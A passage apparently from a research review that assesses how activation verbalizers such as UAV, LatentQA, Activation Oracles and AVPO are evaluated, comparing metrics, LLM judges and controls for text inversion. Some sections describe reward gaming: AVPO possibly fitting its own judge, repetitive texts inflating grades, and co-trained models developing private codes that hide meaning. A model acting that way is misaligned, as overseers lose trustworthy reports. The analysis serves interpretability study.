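Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two rows contain the same information. The ± here is the variation between five training runs, while the 0.327 after UAV's ROUGE-L is the variation between 700 questions. The 0.0012 doesn't make the ROUGE-L average more precise.

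The runs reached almost the same loss, but there are no ROUGE-L or BERTScore results for them. The loss measures how well the model predicts each word of the reference when given the correct preceding words. When the model writes its own answer, an early mistake can change everything after it, so runs with similar losses can still have different scores. In the UAV results, changing the decoder from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B lowered the loss by 0.075, more than 60 times the standard deviation between seeds, but BERTScore went from 0.369 to 0.368.

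*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains why repeated runs can't replace a confidence interval over questions. Suppose one model always gets the same 50 out of 100 true/false questions right and another always gets the same 52. Repeating the test would show no variation. But with a different 100 questions, either score could easily change by five, so the test is no evidence that the second model is better.

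An interval over questions can't replace repeated training either. Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Statistically significant differences within these pairs were more common than chance would predict on one question-answering test and less common on another. So the paired bootstrap supports the claim that one trained UAV model scores higher than one trained LatentQA model. To support the claim that the UAV method scores higher, Zhao and colleagues would need to train models with each method several times and compare the scores.

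Training settings are another source of variation. The UAV model for Qwen3-4B activations uses an older recipe with a rank-16 LoRA, whereas the adapted LatentQA and Activation Oracles models use rank 64, so they have more trainable weights in the decoder. LatentQA trained for at most five passes through the data, at a nearly constant learning rate because of how its schedule was set up. Zhao and colleagues note that LatentQA's final settings still need checking against archived records. Better settings for either method could plausibly change its average by more than 0.019.

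Intervals often leave out variation of this kind. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors for scores from language-model judges were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for choices such as the judge and its prompt wording. ROUGE-L needs no judge, but the UAV scores depend on how Qwen3-14B worded the references, and a different model would have worded them differently. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate how much of the variation comes from each source and how hard each question is. For UAV, such a model would need scores from several training runs and, ideally, several sets of references.

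## Do the scores follow human and model judgments of correctness?

To find out whether answers with higher scores are more often correct, researchers have people or language models grade the answers and then compare the grades with the scores. A confidence interval isn't enough, because it shows only how precisely a test measures an average score.

### Human ratings of open-ended answers

In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) had people rate generated answers from 1 to 5. Metrics that count shared words correlated fairly well with these ratings on the free-answer datasets of the time, but less well on a multiple-choice dataset that the team had converted to free answers. BERTScore did not correlate more strongly with the ratings than the older metrics did.

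Paragraph-length answers were harder to score. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed that copying the question or picking a random answer from the training data could compete with real systems on ROUGE-L. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) asked experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers, and none of the automatic metrics it tested predicted their choices.

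Some researchers also use ROUGE to label answers as hallucinations (confident false statements) when they test hallucination detectors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with human labels and found that ROUGE had high recall but very low precision. When they replaced ROUGE with a language model judge, the measured performance of some detectors fell by up to 45.9%.

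*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tests ROUGE-L on short answers. In the study, 36 language models answered questions from 15 benchmarks, four of which require answers from a given passage, as SQuAD does. For these four, a program extracted the text after "Final answer", calculated its ROUGE-L against the reference and marked it right or wrong using a cutoff of 0.5. The ground-truth labels came from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large language model, and matched 97.5% of 3,212 judgments made by eleven people.

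The table shows how often, as a percentage, each marking method agreed with the labels. The last column gives the results for a small model that the team trained for marking.

| Benchmark | ROUGE-L | Qwen3-14B as judge | Gemma-3-12B as judge | Trained marking model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 75.6 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD-v2 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| CoQA | 67.0 | 80.9 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
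| DROP | 77.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |

ROUGE-L erred mostly by rejecting correct answers that used too many words. It understated Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on these benchmarks by 30.8 percentage points, even though the program reliably found that model's final answers. It understated other models' accuracy by less, so the rankings changed too. Among the 36 models, Qwen3-4B moved up by an average of 7.0 places and Qwen3-8B moved down by 7.2.

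UAV averages ROUGE-L scores without a cutoff, so these error rates don't apply to it directly. A better cutoff wouldn't separate all correct answers from incorrect ones, because "It is in northern France" and "the Kita-ku district" both score 0.333 against their references, and only the answer about France is correct.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) studied dialogue, where many different replies can be acceptable. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations, and language models proposed the next line. Five people rated how closely each proposal matched the writer's line in content and style, and separately whether it was a reasonable reply. In one example about a printer, a rater judged the model's reply reasonable even though it shared only some of the content of the writer's line and differed in style. Across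 about 30,700 sets of ratings, the older automatic metrics were unreliable, and so were language-model judges that worked without the writer's line. Combining several judges improved the correlation with the human ratings by about 30%.

UAV's gist questions are closer to dialogue than SQuAD's questions are, because a passage has many acceptable summaries. But judging whether a reply is reasonable differs from judging whether a summary is correct, so the dialogue study is only indirect evidence about the gist questions.

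### UAV's test with two judges

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes a small test with language models as judges, and lists the lack of human raters as a limitation. Zhao and colleagues drew 50 random answers for each question type and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, along with the source text and the question. The judges didn't see the reference answer, so a poor reference couldn't affect their grades. They graded each answer from 0 to 5 for topic and, separately, for the accuracy of its details. A grade of 3 or more means the source text supports the answer at least partially.

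| Question type | Judge | Average for topic | Topic 3 or more | Average for detail | Detail 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact retrieval | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.60 | 70% | 1.78 | 24% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 3.36 | 64% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Comprehension | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.06 | 54% | 1.76 | 24% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.56 | 40% | 1.44 | 26% |
| Gist | GPT-4.1-mini | 1.34 | 16% | 0.62 | 6% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.42 | 8% | 0.38 | 4% |

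On fact questions, UAV usually gets the topic right but the details wrong, as in the paper's example of the wrong answer about Syria and Lebanon. On gist questions, it usually gets both wrong.

The high topic grades for facts are probably a bit generous. A question about someone's political affiliation already reveals what kind of answer is expected, so "Republican" is on topic whatever the activation contains. Some of the gap of more than 50 percentage points between fact and gist questions may therefore come from the questions themselves, since "What is the main idea of this text?" doesn't reveal the topic.

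The samples are also small. For GPT-4.1-mini, 24% is 12 of 50 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 37%. The 6% for gist is three answers, with an interval from about 2% to 16%. Both judges graded the same answers, so adding a second judge doesn't narrow these intervals. The large gap between fact and gist questions in topic scores is reliable, but the order of fact and comprehension questions in detail scores isn't, because GPT-4.1-mini gave them almost identical averages.

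### Do the metrics put the question types in the same order?

Zhao and colleagues report average ROUGE-L and BERTScore values for each question type over the full test set. The BERTScore ranking matches the judges', with fact questions highest (0.374), followed by comprehension (0.343) and gist (0.247). On ROUGE-L, comprehension questions score highest (0.297), followed by fact (0.233) and gist (0.204).

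Token F1 and chrF have no separate published averages for comprehension and gist questions, but the column averages are enough to compare fact questions with the other two types combined. The right-hand column below weights the judges' averages for comprehension and gist by the number of questions of each type in the full test set.

| Measure | Fact questions | Comprehension and gist questions together |
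| --- | --- | --- |
| Token F1 | 0.229 | 0.293 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.233 | 0.272 |
| chrF | 0.244 | 0.276 |
| BERTScore | 0.374 | 0.318 |
| Topic, GPT-4.1-mini | 3.60 | 2.61 |
| Topic, Qwen2.5-14B | 3.36 | 2.27 |
| Detail, GPT-4.1-mini | 1.78 | 1.47 |
| Detail, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.90 | 1.17 |

Fact questions get lower scores than the rest on token F1, ROUGE-L and chrF, which count shared words or characters, but higher scores from BERTScore and both judges. This is probably because the references for fact questions are so short that a wrong answer gets almost no partial credit. The scores on those three metrics are therefore not good evidence that UAV is better at comprehension than at facts.

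This is only weak support for BERTScore. Three question types can be ranked in only six ways, so a match could easily be luck, and the metric averages cover all 1,500 questions while the grades cover 150. A better test would be whether answers with higher scores also get higher grades within each question type. Zhao and colleagues don't report that correlation, although they could estimate it roughly from the 150 graded answers.

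### Do the metrics put the methods in the same order?

Most readers want to use the scores to compare methods, but the judges in the UAV paper graded only UAV. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao et al., September 2026) later retrained or reran the same methods on a new set of 1,560 short texts, each with one gist question and one detail question. Qwen3-32B graded the answers from 0 to 4 against the source text, and the paper divides these grades by 4.

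Both papers include activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ROUGE-L and BERTScore columns below come from the UAV paper and the grades from the later one.

| Method | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge's grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAV, Llama decoder | 0.286 | 0.379 | 0.492 |
| LatentQA | 0.285 | 0.370 | 0.475 |
| UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder | 0.274 | 0.369 | 0.439 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.273 | 0.362 | 0.423 |
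| SelfIE | 0.066 | −0.136 | 0.120 |
| Patchscopes | 0.071 | −0.147 | 0.027 |

BERTScore ranks the methods in the same order as the judge, and ROUGE-L differs only in the bottom two places. The two papers used different questions, training data and, for some methods, layers, so the agreement is closer than one might expect from metrics that score so many single answers wrongly. Errors on single answers can cancel out in an average, as they did in the translation tests of BERTScore. The four trained methods had also all learned to write the same kind of answer, which helps. But their scores are close together, and a random order of four methods would match the judge's one time in 24.

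The grades also suggest that format probably explains only a small part of the gap between trained and untrained methods. The judge was told to grade shared information and ignore format, but SelfIE still got only about a quarter of LatentQA's grade, about the same ratio as on ROUGE-L. However, the judge also gave no credit for vague statements, which may be common in SelfIE's answers.

The later paper is less helpful for assessing UAV's small lead over LatentQA. With Llama activations and a Llama decoder, the judge scored UAV 0.017 higher, with no confidence interval reported. The paired bootstrap supported UAV's lead on Qwen3-4B activations, but no judge has compared the two methods there.

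### Training a verbalizer to raise a score

Researchers can also test a metric by using it as a training reward. If a higher score means a better answer, a model that learns to raise the score should also get better grades. Zhao and colleagues tried this with several rewards in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. In their method, AVPO, one model reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing any question, and another model answers questions using the reconstruction.

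During training, the model first writes eight reconstructions for each activation. A program scores them and pairs the best with the worst, leaving out pairs that are too close. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs, then makes the better text more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

For the gist reward, Qwen3-32B uses only the reconstruction to answer a question about the main idea, then grades its answer against the source text. The detail reward works the same way, with a question about a specific point. Another reward measures how many names and numbers the reconstruction shares with the source. The BERTScore reward compares the whole reconstruction with the source, using settings the team reported in full.

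The following results are for Qwen3-4B activations after one round of DPO. A dash marks a value that the paper doesn't give.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist grade | Detail grade | Match of names and numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | – |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
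| Names and numbers | – | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| Gist 35%, detail 35%, names and numbers 30% | – | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Using BERTScore as the reward improved neither BERTScore nor the grades. The gist reward raised both grades considerably but lowered BERTScore by 0.076. Zhao and colleagues conclude that BERTScore alone doesn't reliably indicate whether a reconstruction preserves the source information.

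The BERTScore row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because training didn't raise BERTScore. A rise in BERTScore alongside falling grades would have shown directly that a model can gain on the metric without improving. Instead, the training had little effect, possibly because the model had already learned to reproduce the source text word for word, which left little for a similarity reward to add. The drops in the grades, 0.007 and 0.003, are also too small to mean much, since the improvements across five random seeds of the combined-reward training had standard deviations of about 0.01.

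The gist row is the stronger evidence, because the grades rose by 0.109 and 0.087 while BERTScore fell. Anyone choosing between the two models by BERTScore would have kept the one with the lower grades. But the drop in BERTScore may reflect a real loss, since the match of names and numbers also fell, from 0.232 to 0.201. The new reconstructions conveyed the main idea better but reproduced specifics less well. In the paper's other experiments, DPO also made the texts longer, which tends to lower BERTScore's precision.

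Adding the names-and-numbers reward recovered most of the lost specifics but made the gist moderately worse. The team chose the combination in the last row as its default.

### When the same model sets the reward and the grade

Qwen3-32B provided the gist and detail rewards, answered the test questions from the reconstructions, and graded those answers. AVPO could therefore have learned to write text that scores well with Qwen3-32B without conveying more about the source.

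Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's grades on 2,000 answers with those of two other models. The rank correlation was 0.878 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.881 with Llama-3.3-70B. This makes it unlikely that the grades are peculiar to Qwen3-32B, but all three models could share the same errors, and no person graded the answers.

A second test used different graders and unfamiliar kinds of text: 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. GPT-4.1-mini graded answers that could be worded in many ways, and fixed rules checked names, ages and sexes. Qwen3-32B still answered the questions from the reconstructions. The table shows the results for Llama activations before DPO and after four rounds, along with Qwen3-32B's results with no text and with the original text.

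| Question | Grader | Before DPO | After four rounds | No text | Original text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent of the request | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Category of harm | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Patient's main complaint | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Another clinical finding | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Age, within two years | Rule | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
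| Sex | Rule | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Name | Rule | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The improvement on intent and complaint held up under a different judge, so it probably isn't just an artifact of using Qwen3-32B as the judge. But when scored with the rules, the reconstructions after four rounds were no better than no text at all for identifying the patient's sex, and not much better for identifying age. The rewards rarely depended on either.

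The clinical results are less certain than they would be with 250 different patients, because the 250 summaries describe only ten fictional patients, with 25 summaries each. A change on two or three patients could therefore produce most of a drop.

Repetition is another reason for caution, because grades can rise as texts become more repetitive. Zhao and colleagues counted a reconstruction as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences were repeats. When Mistral-Small-24B decoded its own activations, the share of repetitive texts rose from 0.3% before DPO to 30.1% after one round and 55.5% after four. The average grade also rose, from 0.473 to 0.523 and then 0.587.

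The grading procedure explains how both could happen. The judge is given the source text, the question and the short answer, but not the reconstruction. If a reconstruction repeats itself six times and contains the right fact once, Qwen3-32B can extract the fact and the judge will give full marks. This is a sensible way to measure how much information the reconstruction contains, but it doesn't measure whether a person would find it readable.

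### Yes/no agreement with a reference

The simplest way to use a judge is to ask whether an answer agrees with the reference. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) does this for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into thousands of directions. Its verbalizer receives one direction and generates a short explanation of what it represents, such as "forever".

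The reference comes from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue in which language models have described each feature from the texts that activate it most. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads both explanations and answers yes or no. It is instructed to answer yes if the explanations are synonyms, overlap strongly or have a strong direct association, or if one covers a subset of the other. The score is the percentage of yes answers.

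The best verbalizer scored 52.3% on 1,000 features whose references had passed a quality filter and 56.1% on 1,000 that had passed a stricter one. Before training, the same model scored 1.6% and 1.2%, so not every answer passes under the lenient instructions. A percentage is easy to interpret, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for 1,000 features.

For verbalizers like UAV, this would fix some of the worst errors of word counting. "It is in northern France" would presumably get a yes against "France", and "former soldiers" a yes against "Military veterans". But "Europe" should also get a yes because it includes France, even though that answer loses most of the information.

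Agreement also depends on the reference being right. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features by hand and found no coherent pattern in the most activating texts for 155 of them. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. They therefore filtered the references, but they note that the score still can't establish that an explanation is correct. UAV's references describe a visible passage, which is much easier, but the paper reports no similar check.

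### Questions answered from the generated text

AVPO's procedure works without a reference answer:

1. The verbalizer writes a text from the activation without seeing a question.
2. A separate model answers a question using only that text.
3. A judge grades the answer against the source text.

Because the verbalizer isn't given the question, it can't use the wording to guess the answer. The answering model still can, and it is instructed always to give its best guess. The columns for no text and the original text in the table above show how much this matters. For a patient's sex, an accuracy of 0.70 is no better than guessing. Similar baselines would make ROUGE-L averages easier to interpret, as baseline rescaling does for BERTScore.

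This method needs two more model calls per question, and its score depends on which questions are used. If no question covers the patient's age, the score won't show that it is missing from the text.

### F1 over names and numbers

A rule-based program can check specific details without a judge. The one used for AVPO labels the parts of speech in both texts, keeps the proper nouns and numbers, lowercases them, removes duplicates and calculates F1 on the two sets. In the paper's example, the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London". One item matches, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

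On short factual answers, comparing only the names would often work better than token F1. If the reference answer is "France", then "It is in northern France" would score 1 instead of 0.333, because France is the only name in it, and "Belgium" would score 0.

But a set of names doesn't show who did what to whom, so "Syria left Lebanon" and "Lebanon left Syria" would match perfectly, as they do on token F1. The rule also has no list of alternative names, and it can't score a text without any names or numbers, which excludes many tweets and film reviews. It's most useful alongside a judge, as a warning that an apparently better verbalizer has started to lose specifics.

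### A small model trained to mark answers

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a 210-million-parameter model only to mark answers. It reads the question, the answer and the reference, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on about a million examples labeled by Nemotron-Super-v1.5. It takes about a fifth of a second to mark an answer on a laptop processor.

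The small model agreed with the labels on HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2 more often than judges more than 50 times its size, but it had been trained on both benchmarks. Gemma-3-12B did better on CoQA and DROP, which were not in the small model's training data. The same model also produced the training and test labels, which somewhat favours the small model. It would be an alternative to ROUGE-L that takes little compute when a verbalizer produces thousands of answers, but someone would first have to check its judgments against people's on answers about activations.

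### Errors that judges make

Language-model judges vary widely in quality. On CoQA, JudgeLM-33B, a model built for evaluation, agreed with the labels only 31.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the much smaller Gemma-3-12B. JudgeLM grades answers from 1 to 10, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted only grades above 5 as correct, which may explain part of its low agreement.

The small and large versions of BLEURT, a trained similarity metric, both agreed with the CoQA labels 23.5% of the time, and their agreement rates were almost identical on every other benchmark too. A bad cutoff probably made both versions mark nearly every answer wrong. If so, about three quarters of the CoQA answers were correct, and marking every answer correct would have agreed with the labels more often than ROUGE-L did (67.0%).

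Reasonable judges disagree about the same answers. In the UAV test, GPT-4.1-mini gave 27 of the 50 comprehension answers a topic score of at least 3, and Qwen2.5-14B gave 20 answers such a score. Judges can also get facts wrong, as the judge in the Greek examination study did on the candy problem. Subasic and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges often do no better than non-experts and are less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Reading activations is a fairly unfamiliar task, but comparing a short answer with a 64-token passage is more familiar.

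Grades depend as much on the judge's instructions as on the model used as the judge. The judge in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* must give 0 to a wrong name, date or place, even if it is of the right type, so "the Kita-ku district" should get 0. UAV's judges could give the same answer a good grade for topic, since it names a part of Osaka. A judge following SAEVerbalizer's instructions might accept it as closely associated. Grades from different papers are therefore no more comparable than ROUGE-L scores computed with different software.

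A grade for correctness also treats a missing answer and an invented one alike. On the patient summaries, UAV, LatentQA and Activation Oracles gave the right name at most 9% of the time and an invented one 87% to 99% of the time. After four rounds, AVPO was right 3% of the time, but it invented a name in 10% of cases and usually gave none. By accuracy alone, UAV (8%) and LatentQA (9%) look better than AVPO. Someone using a verbalizer to find out what a model has read might still prefer AVPO, because giving no name is less misleading than giving a false one. Token F1 and ROUGE-L wouldn't show the difference either, since both give zero to a false name and to a missing one.

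## What a high score shows about the activation

If UAV answers "France" to the question about Bacqueville, the answer is correct, but the activation may not have encoded the country. UAV could have produced the answer in at least three other ways.

The decoder may guess the answer from the question. UAV's training data includes nearly 28,000 question–answer pairs about places, so the decoder can learn which countries come up often. It may also use facts stored in its weights. If the activation conveys only "Normandy", Qwen3-4B can infer "France". Or the decoder may recover most of the sentence about Bacqueville and then answer from that text. The reconstruction stage of UAV's training encourages this.

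Each of the four metrics gives the answer "France" the same score however the decoder arrived at it, and so does a judge that reads the source text. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change the verbalizer's input and see how the score changes.

In one published answer, UAV described a passage about Kim Kardashian's favourite magazine covers as being about watching the film *Paper Towns* for the second time. The same film appears in its answer about a passage on Michigan's early days in college football. Neither passage mentions the film, so the decoder probably uses something from its training when it gets little information from the activation.

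A fallback answer is much harder to notice when it happens to be right. One question was whether a chatbot message put any constraints on the response. UAV's answer, "Yes, the response must be no more than 50 words", matched the reference exactly. Either the activation contained the limit, or the decoder produced it because similar limits are common in the training data.

### UAV's tests without the activation

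*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares the full method with five versions that lack a part or have a faulty one.

| Version | What it tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base decoder, no adapter | Guessing by a model with no special training | Poor, especially on facts |
| Base decoder with a random adapter | Whether arbitrary soft tokens help | No improvement |
| Base decoder with an adapter trained only on reconstruction | Whether reconstruction training is enough | Modest improvement |
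| Training on mismatched activations and target texts | Whether the correct pairing matters | Not discussed in the paper |
| Fine-tuned decoder, no adapter | Guessing by a model that knows the task | Much better than the base decoder on classification-style questions, weak on facts and gist |
| Full UAV | | Best on facts and gist |

The base decoder is a weak baseline because it hasn't learned how long the answers should be or how they usually begin. The fine-tuned decoder has learned both, so its score is the right baseline for UAV. The fine-tuned decoder's good results on classification-style questions make sense, because many of the reference answers open with stock phrases and a film review has only a few likely verdicts. It can't predict the name of a film's director from such patterns.

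If a decoder can get much of the "Classification" score without the activation, that column will hardly separate a good verbalizer from a mediocre one. The results on Qwen3-4B activations are consistent with this. The ROUGE-L averages of UAV, Activation Oracles and LatentQA are all between 0.264 and 0.272 in the "Classification" column, but range from 0.129 to 0.233 on facts.

Suppose a verbalizer's average score is 0.27 with the activation and 0.21 without it (invented numbers). The activation then adds 0.06, and a paired bootstrap over the questions would give a confidence interval for that gain. This comparison is still needed when BERTScore is rescaled against a baseline, because a verbalizer that has learned the answer format could score well above zero without any activation.

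Testing the fine-tuned decoder without soft tokens may make UAV look slightly better than it should, because the decoder always had them in front of the question during training and the input is now unfamiliar. A decoder trained from the start on questions and answers alone would probably score higher. Another option is to leave UAV intact and give it an activation from a different passage, so that the input has its usual form and only the content is wrong.

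A low score doesn't show that the information is missing from the activation. Zhao and colleagues first trained UAV only on classification and gist questions. After further training on fact questions, its BERTScore rose from 0.143 to 0.366 on facts and fell from 0.314 to 0.195 on the original tasks. The donor's activations hadn't changed, so both shifts came from the verbalizer.

### A baseline that reads the text

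UAV's controls withhold both the activation and the passage, so they test only for guessing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline that receives the text. The paper uses "privileged" to mean information that researchers can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

The test used six sets of facts from earlier verbalization research, such as countries' currencies, athletes' sports and products' manufacturers. LatentQA and Patchscopes received a question about the input text and activations from that text. The baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model, received the question and the text itself instead of activations. An answer counted as correct if the expected string, such as "dollar", appeared anywhere in its first 20 tokens, ignoring capitalization. The table shows the average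 accuracy over the six sets.

| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With Llama, LatentQA did significantly better than the text-only model on athletes' sports and positions, and significantly worse on the countries that foods come from. But a verbalizer can get a good average score on this benchmark without any privileged information if it has learned the same facts as the donor.

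The scoring rule also affects these numbers. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them was correct. With only one attempt, using activations from layer 15, its average for Llama fell to about 0.10. The text-only baseline always had one attempt, and a wordy response could run past the 20-token limit before giving the answer. The rule therefore favoured Patchscopes and probably understated the baseline's performance. Unlike ROUGE-L, the rule doesn't penalize extra words within that limit.

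Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from layer-15 activations, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstruction and the question. With activations from every token, this method averaged 0.64 over the six sets, the same as LatentQA. With a single activation, the best version averaged about 0.31, below Patchscopes with many attempts but well above Patchscopes with one.

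UAV also works from a single activation, so the lower figure is the more relevant one. But UAV's adapter learns to reconstruct texts from the same sources as the test passages, whereas the inversion model was tested on an unfamiliar kind of text. Recovering the passage could therefore realistically explain many of UAV's correct answers. AVPO, the later method from Zhao's team, is designed to work this way.

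### Facts that only the donor knows

The clearest test for the verbalizer's own knowledge is to teach the donor facts that the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues did this by fine-tuning donors on biographies of invented people that included details such as their country and favourite food.

In one version of the data, the biographical details matched common associations with the people's names. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, although its verbalizer had not been trained on the biographies. The researchers then shuffled the details among the people and trained a new donor, and accuracy fell to 3%. Shuffling should have made little difference if the verbalizer had been reading the donor's knowledge, so most of the 72% must have come from associations with the names.

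In another version, both the names and the details were made up, so there were no associations to use. The next table gives the average accuracy on six details per person.

| Donor trained on the biographies | Verbalizer trained on them | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last row matters most because its donor was never trained on the biographies. A verbalizer that reported only the donor's knowledge should have scored zero there, but both methods did about as well as when the donor had learned the facts.

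The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret because a verbalizer that has never seen an invented word is unlikely to write it, whatever the activation contains. For the other two rows, the team used a larger set of people with at most ten possible answers per detail, so a verbalizer that had only learned the list of answers would sometimes be right by chance. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the donor's activations) averaged only 0.25 on the larger set, so these activations may not contain much easily extracted information about the people.

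In the secret-word task, Activation Oracles sometimes name a word that isn't in the text, so verbalizers can convey information that only the donor has. But success on questions about a visible passage doesn't show that they are doing so.

### Questions that the passage can't answer

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) uses the term "text inversion" for reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. The paper describes text inversion as one of the main obstacles to evaluating Activation Oracles and introduces AObench, a set of 11 evaluations designed partly to avoid this problem.

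One of these evaluations takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that relied only on those tokens would give the same answer each time, so different answers are good evidence that it uses the activation. But the activation can also carry information about earlier text, so the answers may differ because the oracle is reconstructing that text.

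Other evaluations depend on something the text doesn't state. The oracle has to detect that a puzzle is missing necessary information, name a secret word, or predict the donor's answer if someone interrupted its reasoning. AObench also checks separately for invented details and vagueness, since a vague answer is rarely wrong.

After an adjustment for chance, the original Activation Oracle recipe scored 0.244 on AObench, and an improved recipe scored 0.435. The largest gain came from new training questions. To write each one, a language model split the donor's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing a question that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle then had to answer it from the donor's activations on the first part.

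The team also compared an oracle with a baseline, Qwen3-8B reading the full text, on explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation, matched the baseline with about 20 activations, and exceeded it with 50, scoring 2.10. In an early experiment, a model trained on the text instead of the activations performed about as well as the oracle, but Bauer and colleagues don't consider that strong evidence. They also warn that judges are noisy on open-ended answers and that several of their scores change with the wording of the prompt.

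*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested oracles on three tasks where text inversion can't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three. When the task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the donor had written any of it, the oracle produced the same few numbers for every problem. The paper recommends that future evaluations include, as standard, a test without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

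Part of that failure may be due to the scoring. One of the three tasks was to tell whether the donor had changed its answer to please the user. On a task of this kind, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But in 83% of pairs made up of one case where "Yes" was correct and one where "No" was correct, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the "Yes" case.

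### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to avoid the need for a reference answer. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the score. Unlike ROUGE-L, this method uses the activation, but it scores the description as a whole and doesn't verify each claim.

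Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims by changing them. Suppose a description mentions "a chemist born in 1902". Change the year to 1911 and rebuild the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt vector is just as close to the original, the score provides no evidence for the year. In symbols, the effect of a claim c in a description z is

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

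where r is the reconstruction score, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. A claim counts as grounded if Δ is above a chosen threshold.

For a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, r averaged 0.84, but only 1.6% to 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, depending on the threshold. Those percentages are lower bounds, because in a control experiment a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But r stayed high after paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it mostly reflects the general topic.

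A false claim can help the reconstruction. If a verbalizer always writes "silver" when the text mentions copper, a reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to treat "silver" as meaning copper. The rebuilt activation is then accurate even though the description is wrong. Dingeto found private codes like this in small models trained on artificial stories, where every fact was known. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 with a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's descriptions.

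Newer evaluations score usefulness and accuracy separately. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave one judge only the description and had it answer classification questions about the source text or choose the text's true continuation from ten options. A second judge compared each claim in the description with the source. For four NLAs released by Anthropic, the first judge was right on 79% to 86% of the classification questions and 97% to 99% of the continuations. The second judge found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source. A mostly inaccurate description can still be useful if it conveys enough of the topic for a judge to pick the right option.

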